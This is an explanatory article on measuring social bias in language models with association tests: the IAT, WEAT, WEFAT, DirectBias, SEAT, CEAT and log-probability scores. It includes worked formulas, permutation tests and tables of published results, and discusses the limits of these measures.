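# Association tests for bias in language models that write text: what WEAT and its successors measure, and where they mislead

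## What is an association test, and what does it count as bias?

An association test measures how strongly words for one group are associated with a set of attributes, compared with words for another group. For example, a tester who suspects that career and family are linked to gender might use women's names and men's names as the target words, and words about career and family as the attribute words. The result is a single number, the association score, which is positive when the associations match the stereotype and negative when they are the reverse of it.

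The first association test, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), infers people's associations from how fast they sort words. Psychologists Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz presented it in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (1998). The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), applies the same idea to software. It keeps the psychologists' word lists but replaces reaction times with a measure of how close words are to each other in a computer's representation of language. Researchers later developed versions for models that write text, and they still use them. For example, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with and without step-by-step reasoning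 on the LLM Word Association Test, which prompts a model to assign each word in a list to one of two groups.

### Sorting flowers and insects

Greenwald and colleagues begin with a thought experiment. A person says "hello" to male faces and "goodbye" to female faces as fast as possible, then does the same with male and female names. The task is still easy when the faces and names are mixed. Now suppose the rule for names is reversed, so that the person says "hello" to male faces and female names, and "goodbye" to female faces and male names. Each rule is easy on its own, but when the faces and names are mixed, the person has to slow down to avoid mistakes. The amount they slow down is a measure of how strongly they associate male names with male faces.

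The flowers-and-insects version applies the same trick to liking. Thirty-two psychology students at the University of Washington sat at a keyboard with one key under the left forefinger and one under the right, and the computer timed every press. The procedure had five steps:

1. The student sorts flower names (rose, tulip) from insect names (bee, wasp), with one key for each.
2. The student sorts pleasant words (happy, peace) from unpleasant ones (rotten, ugly), with the same two keys.
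3. All four kinds of word now appear in the same run. Flowers share a key with pleasant words, and insects share the other with unpleasant words.
4. Flowers and insects swap keys, and the student practises the new arrangement.
5. All four kinds appear together again, but now insects share a key with pleasant words.

Half of the students did the two mixed runs in the opposite order. On average, students took about 167 milliseconds longer per word when insects shared a key with pleasant words than when flowers did. Most of that gap came from students slowing down when insects were paired with pleasant words, since they sorted flowers and pleasant words together about as fast as they had sorted a single pair of categories.

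Greenwald and colleagues took the gap to show that people associate flowers with pleasantness more strongly than they do insects, and therefore have a more positive attitude towards flowers. This is an inference from response speed, and psychologists still dispute how far it holds. The gap also depended on the order of the pairings. Across this test and a similar one with musical instruments and weapons, it averaged 223 milliseconds for students who paired flowers or instruments with pleasant words first, and 129 milliseconds for those who did so second.

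People will readily say they prefer flowers. The method was attractive because it might also detect attitudes they would rather not state. In a later experiment, white students who described themselves as unprejudiced responded faster when white names shared a key with pleasant words than when black names did. In the flower experiment, scores correlated only weakly with the students' questionnaire answers (an average of 0.19). Greenwald and colleagues had expected the two measures to diverge, but they also pointed out that when nearly everyone shares a preference, there is little variation from which to measure a correlation.

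### From reaction times to word vectors

Software needs a different measure, such as how often words appear near each other in ordinary text. "Peanut butter" often appears near "jelly", and "king" near "queen" and "crown". Words about people follow similar patterns. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* reviews findings that female terms appear more often near nursing words and male terms near doctor words, and that many such patterns appear even in children's books and in adults' speech to children.

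A word vector, or embedding, turns this company into a list of numbers that stands for the word. In the simplest kind, each number counts how often some other word appears nearby. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give these counts from Wikipedia:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

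Each row is a vector. To compare two of them, one multiplies the matching entries, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both vectors. The result is the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity ranges from −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions, to 1, for vectors that point the same way. "Digital" and "information" have a similarity of 0.996, and "cherry" and "information" 0.018. The formula divides by the vectors' lengths because common words have large counts everywhere and would otherwise look similar to almost anything.

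Practical systems use shorter vectors, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers, which a program learns from text instead of building them from word counts. The word2vec software, for instance, goes through a large body of text, moving the vector for "apricot" closer to that of a word that appears near it, such as "jam", and away from those of randomly chosen words. The individual numbers no longer have a clear meaning, but words used in similar ways still tend to have vectors that are close together.

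WEAT assumes that closeness between word vectors is analogous to response speed in the IAT. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues say that if "programmer" lies nearer to "man" than to "woman", this suggests a gender stereotype but is far from conclusive, because most words have several meanings and any single pair is noisy. WEAT therefore uses whole lists of words. The vectors come from the pooled writing of many people and don't describe any individual's mind, so their nearest human counterpart is an average IAT result for a population.

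Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, so the vector for "mouse" has to cover both the rodent and the computer device. Newer language models instead compute a contextual vector, which represents one occurrence of a word and depends on the sentence around it. This handles "mouse" much better, but it means a tester has no single vector for "Julia" to use in the test.

### How a generative model writes

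A generative model is a language model that writes free text in answer to a prompt. It produces the text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the probability of the next token is 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the" and 0.15 for "your". If the program draws "all", the most likely next token is then "the", at 0.77. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to different answers, so anyone who studies the output needs many samples.

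The probabilities come from training on a very large amount of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the model's internal weights after each wrong prediction. The model learns grammar, facts and other patterns this way. Jurafsky and Martin note that a model trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he" might come to associate professors only with male pronouns.

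After this first stage, alignment training teaches the model to be helpful and to avoid offensive output. Developers often do this by giving the model pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusting its weights so that it produces the preferred kind.

A model with such training may well reject the premise when someone asks whether men are better at leadership, an example from *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025). But it may still have the associations from the first stage. Bai, Wang and colleagues devised a word-pairing test, now known as the LLM Word Association Test, to look for associations in models that pass the direct questions (*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, 2024).

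### Association, portrayal and treatment

People who run these tests mean different things by "bias". Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use the word in a machine-learning sense, to mean prior information, which includes any regularity that a system has drawn from data. They consider bias in this sense necessary for intelligence, and it can be harmless, as with the link between flowers and pleasantness. They reserve "prejudice" for biases with harmful consequences, and argue that telling prejudice from other bias takes knowledge of a society, not just an algorithm. Bai and colleagues follow social psychology and use "bias" for stereotypical associations. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes for social groups that arise from history and differences in power.

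A headline figure for "bias" could refer to any of three different things. One is a statistical association between words in a body of text or in a model trained on it.

Another kind of bias is stereotyped portrayal, which can only be found in a piece of writing. Lin and Li reproduce two reference letters that a model wrote for 22-year-old students at the same university, from prompts that differed only in name and gender. In the letters, Kelly has excellent interpersonal skills and is a pleasure to work with, while Joseph is a natural leader and a role model. Neither letter is rude, and two letters prove little, but the same difference across hundreds of letters would be a worrying pattern.

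Finally, unequal treatment requires a decision. In 2024 tests, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 match job candidates to jobs. It tended to match people with Caucasian names to supervisory jobs, and people whose names sounded African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic to clerical ones.

A system can have one kind of bias without another. A model may contain an association that never appears in its writing, and a screening system may disadvantage a group through a proxy, such as a home address, without using stereotyped words.

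Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed. Gallegos and colleagues include stereotypes and slurs, as well as subtler cases, such as a chatbot that answers "I'm an autistic dad" with "I'm sorry to hear that". Allocational harm occurs when a group gets fewer opportunities or resources, for instance because software that screens résumés passes over its members. Gallegos and colleagues point out that representational harm can contribute to allocational harm. An association score alone is not enough to establish either harm, because someone still has to show that the association reaches a reader or affects a decision.

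This is why researchers distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic measures. An intrinsic measure looks at a model's internal vectors or probabilities. An extrinsic measure looks at what a system does in a task, such as answering questions or ranking applicants. (Usage varies a little. Some researchers draw the line between a model fresh from its first training and the same model after adaptation to a particular job.)

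### One example in four places

Gallegos and colleagues sort bias measures by whether they use a model's vectors, probabilities or generated text. Word-pairing answers are also generated text, but they differ enough from other generated text to be treated here as a fourth kind. The examples of all four kinds use two names, Julia and Ben, and two words, "wedding" and "office", from Bai and colleagues' test. The figures in the first three examples are invented.

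Suppose the vector for "Julia" has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "wedding" and 0.20 with "office", while the vector for "Ben" has 0.15 and 0.25. "Julia" is closer to "wedding" by 0.10 and "Ben" is closer to "office" by 0.10, so their associations differ by 0.20. WEAT averages such differences over lists of words and rescales the result.

**Probabilities.** The tester gives the model the words "On Saturday Julia went to the" and reads the probabilities for the next token, without letting the model write anything. Suppose "wedding" gets 4% and "office" 2%, and replacing Julia with Ben changes these figures to 2% and 4%. The odds of "wedding" over "office" are then four times as high for Julia as for Ben.

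In a free-output test, the model writes stories and the tester counts what appears in them. For example, the model writes a hundred short stories about Julia and a hundred about Ben, from prompts that don't mention an office or a wedding. An office appears in 30 of Julia's stories and 45 of Ben's, and a wedding appears in 20 of hers and 10 of his.

In a word-pairing test, the model receives fourteen words in random order, seven about weddings and seven about offices, with instructions to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is the share of wedding words paired with Julia, plus the share of office words paired with Ben, minus 1. A perfectly stereotyped answer scores 7/7 + 7/7 − 1 = 1. If the model pairs three of the wedding words with Julia and six of the office words with Ben, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or about 0.29.

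Measures on vectors and probabilities are intrinsic. Measures on stories are extrinsic if people use the model to write stories. Answers to the pairing task fit neither label well, because they are output, but hardly anyone would set a model that task outside a test. Lin and Li class these answers with a model's internal "beliefs" rather than its behaviour. To test behaviour, Bai and colleagues wrote separate decision tasks. In one, Julia and Ben are to run two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, and the model has to decide who runs which.

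The choice often depends on access to the model. Reading vectors requires the model's weights, which many companies keep private, but anyone who can type a prompt can collect stories or pairings. The results are also on different scales. The 0.20 is a difference between cosines, the fourfold gap is a ratio of odds, and the 0.29 is a sum of shares, so a larger number on one measure doesn't necessarily mean a stronger association than a smaller number on another.

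## How is the WEAT score calculated, and what did it first show?

WEAT divides the difference between two groups' average associations by the spread of those associations, which puts every result on a scale from −2 to 2. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan posted a draft of the test in August 2016. They published the final version in the journal *Science* the following April, with a few changed figures and a slightly different title, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017). The numbers below come from the *Science* version except where the text mentions the draft.

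### The formulas, with four words

A WEAT test uses two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. For example, X could contain the flowers "rose" and "tulip", Y the insects "wasp" and "bee", A the pleasant words "love" and "peace", and B the unpleasant words "filth" and "poison". Real tests use longer lists, and the cosines in this example are invented.

The first step is to work out how strongly each target word, w, is associated with the attributes:

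$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

Suppose "rose" has a cosine similarity of 0.50 with "love", 0.40 with "peace", 0.10 with "filth" and 0.20 with "poison". Its average is 0.45 for the pleasant words and 0.15 for the unpleasant ones, and subtracting the second from the first gives an association of 0.30. A positive number means the word is closer to the pleasant list. Suppose the same calculation gives 0.20 for "tulip", −0.10 for "wasp" and 0.00 for "bee".

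With $s(w)$ as shorthand for $s(w,A,B)$, the test statistic adds up the associations in each target list and subtracts the second total from the first:

$$T=\sum_{x\in X}s(x)-\sum_{y\in Y}s(y)$$

Here it is (0.30 + 0.20) − (−0.10 + 0.00) = 0.60. This total grows with the length of the lists, so the headline figure is usually the effect size, which uses means and divides by the standard deviation of all the target words' associations:

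$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar s_X$ and $\bar s_Y$ are the average associations of the two target lists, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over both lists together. The flowers average 0.25 and the insects −0.05, a difference of 0.30. All four associations together average 0.10, and the individual words differ from that average by 0.20, 0.10, −0.20 and −0.10. The squares of those four differences average 0.025, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.025, or about 0.158. The effect size is 0.30 / 0.158, or about 1.90.

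The maximum is 2. A test would reach it if both flowers had exactly the same association and both insects had exactly the same lower one. Every word would then lie half the difference away from the overall average, so the standard deviation would be half the difference, and dividing by it gives 2. Any variation within a group makes the standard deviation larger and pulls the effect size down. (This is for the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of words. Some software divides by one less than that, which would give 1.64 here. With 16 target words the choice changes the result by only about 3%.)

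An effect size near 2 therefore means that the two groups barely overlap. The gap between them can still be small, because small differences in cosine produce a large effect size if they are consistent. The effect size also doesn't show that insects are unpleasant, because it only compares them with flowers. If all four associations were 0.50 higher, every word would be closer to the pleasant list than to the unpleasant one, and the effect size would still be 1.90. The IAT is relative in the same way. Bryson (2017), in *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True (A Role for Consciousness)*, objects to the common summary that people find flowers more pleasant than insects, because she thinks one part of an IAT can't be separated from the rest.

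### The permutation test

Four words could line up this neatly by luck. To see how easily, a permutation test ignores which words are flowers and which are insects, divides the four words into two pairs in every possible way, and recalculates the test statistic each time. There are six ways to do it:

| First pair | Second pair | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| rose, tulip | wasp, bee | 0.60 |
| rose, bee | tulip, wasp | 0.20 |
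| rose, wasp | tulip, bee | 0.00 |
| tulip, bee | rose, wasp | 0.00 |
| tulip, wasp | rose, bee | −0.20 |
| wasp, bee | rose, tulip | −0.60 |

The p-value is the share of splits that produce a result at least as large as the real one. Only the real split reaches 0.60, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. That is the lowest p-value possible with four words, and it is well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The separation is almost perfect, but there are too few words to rule out chance.

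The description in *Science* is slightly inconsistent on this point. Caliskan and colleagues describe shuffling the attribute words in the prose, but their formula shuffles the target words, as the table does. The formula also counts only splits that score higher than the real one, which would make the p-value here zero, while the prose includes ties. Ties hardly matter when the word lists are long.

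Two lists of eight words can be split in 12,870 ways, and two lists of 25 in about 126 trillion, so software often tries a random sample of splits. conjugateprior's *Replication Replication*, a guide to rerunning the published tests in the programming language R, uses 1,000. According to the guide, the p-values will be imprecise, but the other figures should match the published ones.

### Vectors and word lists

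As Bryson (2017) explains in *FAQ for our Semantics paper*, she and her co-authors downloaded a public set of word vectors instead of training their own. The vectors were made with GloVe, a program similar in purpose to word2vec, from a web crawl containing 840 billion tokens. Each word has a vector of 300 numbers, derived from the words that appear within a ten-word window. Using ready-made vectors left the researchers fewer choices that could skew the results, and it meant they were testing something developers might use in real products.

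Counting how often "nurse" appears next to "female" and next to "male" is simpler than comparing word vectors, but it can mislead because people often leave out what they assume everyone knows. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) reports that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" is more frequent than "male quarterback", so a direct count would make nurses look more male than quarterbacks. Word vectors are less affected because they draw on all the contexts in which a word appears, so two words can have similar vectors even if they seldom appear together.

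Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from IATs that dealt with general attitudes in society and used words instead of pictures. They followed the originals closely. For example, Greenwald and colleagues had changed two unpleasant words between their flower and race experiments, and the WEAT lists also differ by two words ("agony" and "prison" in one, "bomb" and "evil" in the other).

The main exception was names. Of the 50 African American names in the original race test, 18 were too rare in the web text to use. Caliskan and colleagues removed them, along with 18 randomly chosen European American names to keep the lists equal in length. The remaining African American names were the more common ones, and a word's frequency can itself affect its score.

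### The first results

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests with the GloVe vectors, then repeated them with word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion tokens of Google News. In each row of the table, the first group goes with the first attribute. The IAT column gives the effect size in people, with the number of participants in brackets.

| Target words | Attribute words | IAT | WEAT, GloVe | WEAT, word2vec |
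|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 (32) | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 (32) | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 (26) | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| The same groups, names from a hiring study | Pleasant / unpleasant, 25 words each | – | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| The same groups, names from a hiring study | Pleasant / unpleasant, 8 words each | – | 1.28 | 0.72 |
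| Men's / women's names | Career / family | 0.72 (39,000) | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Maths / arts words | Male / female terms | 0.82 (28,000) | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science / arts words | Male / female terms | 1.47 (91) | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental / physical disease | Temporary / permanent | 1.01 (135) | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 (43,000) | 1.21 | −0.08 |

The flower and instrument tests were a check on the method. People clearly prefer flowers to insects, so a test that failed to find this preference would have been useless. WEAT found it in both sets of vectors, which were learned from text alone.

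The names in the hiring study came from an experiment by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent nearly 5,000 résumés to 1,300 job advertisements and varied only the names. Candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. Caliskan and colleagues found that these names were also closer to pleasant words, and they treat this as additional evidence that implicit bias helps explain the employers' choices. This evidence is indirect, because it shows that the two groups of names had different associations in web text but includes no data on the employers.

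All three gender tests also matched the stereotype. The largest effect size was 1.81, for men's names with career words and women's names with family words. That test uses the names as target words, while the other two use school subjects as targets and terms such as "he", "she", "brother" and "sister" as attributes. Swapping targets and attributes doesn't change the difference between the means, but it changes the effect size, because the standard deviation is always taken over the target words. So the scores of 1.81 for careers and 1.06 for maths don't show that the career stereotype is almost twice as strong.

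The word2vec results are mixed. In the draft, Caliskan and colleagues reported significant results and high effect sizes in every repeat. In the *Science* version, they acknowledge an exception: the effect vanished in the test of young and old people's names (−0.08, with a p-value of 0.57), which they note has short lists and fairly rare words. They still describe the other effects as large, but two of the three race results are only medium by the convention they quote (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). Changing the vectors reduced the score for the names from the original race test from 1.41 to 0.58, but barely changed the scores for flowers and for gender.

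A WEAT score therefore describes one set of vectors and one set of words, and some scores carry over to other vectors much better than others. The gender results have held up well. Charlesworth (2021) later found gender stereotypes in every body of text examined, across different periods, formats and age groups.

Apart from the word2vec repeats, the changes between the draft and the *Science* version are minor. For instance, the number of people in the IAT on science and arts went from 83 to 91, and the p-value for maths and arts went from 0.01 to 0.018. The effect sizes from the GloVe vectors are the same in both versions.

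### Why the two columns are not comparable

The table puts IAT and WEAT results side by side, as the original paper does, but Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. The "subjects" in their experiments are words, not people, so neither the effect sizes nor the p-values have the same meaning as in the IAT. For flowers and insects, for example, the WEAT effect size of 1.50 does not show a stronger bias than the IAT's 1.35.

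Greenwald and colleagues took the difference in each student's response times (on a logarithmic scale), which averaged 0.234, and divided the average by the standard deviation across the 32 students, which was 0.173. The result, 1.35, is large because nearly all the students leaned the same way. The 1.50 from WEAT depends on how much words differ rather than people, and it is large because nearly all the flower names had higher associations than nearly all the insect names.

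The p-values differ in the same way. A small p-value suggests that the result wasn't an accident of which people took part in the IAT, or of how the words were divided into two groups in WEAT. The WEAT p-value can't measure how much the writers of the web text differ from one another, because their writing all went into a single set of vectors.

That also limits which IATs WEAT can reproduce. Greenwald and colleagues had found that Korean American students more easily paired Korean names with pleasant words, while Japanese American students did the same with Japanese names. Bryson explains that she and her co-authors couldn't look for this pattern because they couldn't tell which parts of the web each group had written.

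The direction of the results can be compared. With the GloVe vectors, all eight IAT findings that Caliskan and colleagues tried to reproduce went in the same direction as in people. They suggest from this that the statistics of language may reflect every implicit human bias. Eight findings are a small basis for that, especially since they were chosen partly because suitable word lists existed. Caliskan and colleagues also propose that researchers check whether prejudice could be passed on simply by learning a language before they turn to more complicated explanations. Bryson cautions that the results show that children could pick up prejudice from the way people use words, not that they do.

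Other researchers were working on the same idea. Bryson mentions a 2012 paper that modelled the IAT with short sequences of words instead of vectors, and another on the IAT and word vectors that the journal *Cognition* accepted 14 days after *Science* accepted hers.

### WEFAT: comparing vectors with real statistics

Some associations in text have a factual counterpart. Most nurses are women, for example, so a link between "nurse" and "she" might reflect the workforce. To measure how closely vectors follow such facts, Caliskan and colleagues devised a second method, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). It has only one list of target words, and it gives each word its own score:

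$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\operatorname{std-dev}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

The numerator is the same as the association in WEAT, but WEFAT divides it by the standard deviation of that one word's cosines with all the attribute words. Suppose "nurse" has cosines of 0.50 and 0.40 with two female terms, and 0.30 and 0.20 with two male terms. The means differ by 0.20, the standard deviation of the four cosines is 0.112, and the score is about 1.79. The researcher then plots each word's score against a real-world statistic and measures the correlation.

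Caliskan and colleagues compared how close 50 occupations were to female terms in the GloVe vectors with the share of women in each occupation, using official US figures for 2015. Occupations closer to female terms tended to have a higher share of women. The correlation was 0.90, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 81% of the variation.

This result is striking for software that learned only from text, but the words matched the jobs less closely than the figure suggests. GloVe's vectors represent single words, so the study shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and left out occupations that couldn't be shortened this way.

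The second WEFAT test used 50 first names that both men and women have, such as Kelly, Jordan and Leslie. The names' gender associations in GloVe had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 US census. Some names, such as "Will", are also ordinary words, and GloVe has a single vector for both uses. Caliskan and colleagues therefore dropped the 20% of names whose vectors were furthest from the average of all the name vectors. They suggest that the age of the census data may explain the weaker correlation. conjugateprior notes that it isn't clear how they turned the census data into a gender score for each name.

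A high correlation doesn't show what causes what. Caliskan and colleagues allow that the text may simply reflect who does which job, or that stereotypes in the text may also influence who applies. The correlation also doesn't show whether an accurate association is a prejudice. When people told Bryson she had "proved" prejudices true, she answered that some biases reflect parts of history, and others, such as the old belief that the left hand is bad, are false.

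The draft also compares the word vectors with Google Translate as it was in 2016. Turkish, Finnish and several other languages use the same pronoun for men and women, so a program that translates from them into English has to use "he" or "she". When Caliskan and colleagues put their 50 occupations through Google Translate, it used "he" for most of them and "she" for about a quarter. The gender association of the word vectors predicted the pronoun almost perfectly. Google Translate was a separate system, so the vectors didn't necessarily cause its output. Both may have learned the same patterns from similar text.

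### A gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues, working at the same time, measured gender bias with a direction instead of lists. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives an arrow that points from male to female. One pair of words is unreliable ("man" can also mean people in general), so they took ten pairs, including "woman" and "man" and "daughter" and "son", and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the single direction, g, that best captures what the ten differences share. The bias of a set of words N that ought to be neutral is then their average alignment with g:

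$$\text{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}|\cos(w,g)|^c$$

The exponent c sets how strictly to count small alignments. With c = 1, the word2vec vectors scored 0.08 over 327 occupations. Bolukbasi and colleagues consider this substantial, though two random directions in a 300-dimensional space would average about 0.05. Human ratings are better evidence that the direction captures stereotypes. American crowd workers rated how stereotypically male or female each occupation was, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions between "he" and "she".

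DirectBias ignores signs, so a lean towards "he" and a lean towards "she" both raise it, whereas WEAT would give them opposite signs. DirectBias also needs a direction that represents the bias, while WEAT needs only lists of words. Matched pairs such as "she" and "he" provide a direction for gender, but Caliskan and colleagues doubt that every kind of bias can be represented this way. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted a direction because their main aim was to remove bias, which they did by subtracting each neutral word's component along the gender direction g.

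## How is the test applied to the internal workings of a language model?

WEAT needs one vector per word, but a language model computes new vectors every time a word appears. It does this in stages called layers, each of which produces a new vector for the word by updating the previous one based on the surrounding text. *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (Guo and Caliskan, 2020) gives an example in which four lists of five words, with each word in only two sentences, allow 1,048,576 combinations of vectors, each with its own effect size.

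Testers can use a fixed sentence, sample many sentences, or use probabilities instead of vectors. Researchers first tried all three methods on models from 2018 and 2019. ELMo and BERT compute a token's vector from the words on both sides of it. GPT and GPT-2 are early generative models, in which a token's vector depends only on the text up to that point.

### SEAT: bland sentences

May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, put each word into sentences that add as little meaning as possible, such as "This is Katie." and "Katie is here." Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) applies WEAT's formulas to vectors for the whole sentences. A model produces a vector for every token, so SEAT also needs a rule for getting one vector per sentence. May and colleagues averaged the token vectors for ELMo, took the last token's vector for GPT, and took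 the vector of the special token at the start of the input for BERT.

Averaging the GloVe vectors of the words in each sentence provided a baseline for comparison. The test of men's and women's names with career and family words gave an effect size of 1.74 for the GloVe averages, 0.35 for GPT, 0.08 for BERT and −0.38 for ELMo. The test of flowers and insects gave significant results for all four.

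May and colleagues didn't trust their finding that the newer models appeared less biased, because SEAT gave inconsistent results for very similar stereotypes. In tests of the stereotypes that link men to maths and to science, BERT's p-value was 0.00001 for maths and arts and 0.14 for science and arts, while GPT's were 0.89 and 0.0001. They concluded that words which form one concept for people may not form one for the model. They also warned that although SEAT can detect bias, it can't show that a model has none.

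Part of the disagreement with WEAT came from a programming error. Husse and Spitz (2022) reran the test in *Mind Your Bias* and found that the original code had read ELMo's character vectors instead of its token vectors. With the right vectors, ELMo's career score rose from −0.38 to 1.38. Their BERT score, 1.05, was also much higher than the original, probably because they had cleaned up the templates and used a slightly different version of the model. The error affected only ELMo, so it doesn't explain the odd p-values for BERT and GPT.

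Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the templates but used the vector of the word itself instead of the sentence vector, which also reflects the rest of the sentence. The switch reversed the career score in one version of BERT, from −0.74 to 0.67. In GPT, it lowered the score for men's and women's names with stereotyped occupations from 1.74 to 0.10. Tan and Celis recommend using both kinds of vector because some associations show up with only one of them.

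### CEAT: many real contexts

Guo and Caliskan replaced the templates with real sentences. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) works in four steps:

1. Collect Reddit comments from 2014 that contain the test words.
2. Run the comments through the model and save the vector for each occurrence of a test word.
3. Pick one saved vector at random for every word and calculate the WEAT effect size.
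4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times and combine the results.

The last step borrows a random-effects model from medicine and psychology, where researchers use it to pool studies whose true effects may differ. The combined effect size is a weighted average of the effect sizes from the draws:

$$\text{CES}=\frac{\sum_i v_i\,\text{ES}_i}{\sum_i v_i},\qquad v_i=\frac{1}{V_i+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}$$

Here $V_i$ is the variance of the target words' associations within draw $i$, and $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the estimated variance of the true effect between draws. Draws with a larger $V_i$ get less weight. If $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is much larger than the $V_i$ values, all draws get similar weights and the result is close to a plain average.

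The combined effect size for flowers and insects was 1.40 in ELMo, 0.97 in BERT, 1.04 in GPT and 0.14 in GPT-2. Guo and Caliskan rank GPT-2 as the least biased of the four and suggest that its vectors depend so much on context that general stereotypes get diluted. But GPT-2 scored −0.27 for instruments and weapons, which would mean that it links weapons with pleasantness. The original WEAT study used that test to check the method, so the negative score is a reason to doubt the measurement before drawing conclusions about GPT-2's social biases.

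The choice of context sentences also affected the scores. Guo and Caliskan ran every test twice, once with random sentences and once with the same sentences for all four models. BERT's career score was 0.92 with the random sentences and 0.41 with the shared ones.

Husse and Spitz ran SEAT, the word-level version and CEAT on the same models, including OPT and BLOOM, two open generative models from 2022. These are their scores for names with career and family words:

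| Model | Sentence vector | Word vector in a template | CEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.43 |
| BERT | 1.05 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| OPT | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| BLOOM | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

The methods give similar results for ELMo, but OPT looks strongly biased under one and only slightly biased under another. Across Husse and Spitz's eight tests, results from the sentence and word versions correlated at 0.84 for ELMo and −0.44 for BERT. Eight tests give only a rough estimate of the correlation, but two versions of the same measure should at least rank the associations similarly.

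### Probabilities instead of vectors

BERT learned by filling in blanks, so a tester can read off how likely it thinks a word is in a given place. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, compare two probabilities for a group word such as "he". One is its probability in "___ is a programmer". The other is a baseline, its probability in the same place when the job is blank too. The association between a target word $t$ and an attribute $a$ is

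$$\text{assoc}(t,a)=\log\frac{P(t\mid a\text{ in the sentence})}{P(t\mid a\text{ left blank})}$$

The log probability bias score is the association for "he" minus the association for "she". Suppose BERT gives "he" a probability of 12% and "she" 3% in the sentence about a programmer, and 8% and 4% when the job is blank. Using natural logarithms, the associations are log(12/8) = 0.41 and log(3/4) = −0.29, and the score is 0.69. "He" is four times as likely as "she" for a programmer but already twice as likely when the job is blank, so the score is the logarithm of the remaining factor of two.

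Kurita and colleagues used the WEAT lists to compare this score with WEAT. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.01.

| Test | WEAT on GloVe | WEAT on BERT | Log probability score on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasantness | 1.54* | 0.67 | 0.87* |
| European American / African American, pleasantness | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.89* |
| Men / women, career and family | 1.81* | 0.50 | 1.13* |
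| Men / women, maths and arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85* |
| Men / women, science and arts | 1.25* | 0.88 | 0.96* |

Kurita and colleagues conclude that the probability score is more sensitive, but the comparison isn't quite fair because they changed the words as well as the measure. Only five of the African American names were in BERT's vocabulary, which also meant that the GloVe result was not statistically significant. For the probability score, they instead used a few common words, such as "he", "she", "black" and "white".

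Husse and Spitz couldn't reproduce all of this. With similarly simplified lists, they got scores of 0.41 for flowers and 0.54 for careers, neither significant. With the full lists, the scores were 0.09 and 1.00. Some rare words had probabilities so small that the calculation failed. In their tests, cosine similarity produced more significant results than probabilities did, the opposite of what Kurita and colleagues had found.

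The baseline may not remove a model's general preference for male words. Kurita and colleagues found that 88.5% of well-paid job titles were more strongly associated with "he" than with "she", but so were 80.0% of positive character traits and 78.9% of negative ones. The result for job titles may therefore reflect that general preference as well as, or instead of, a stereotype about status.

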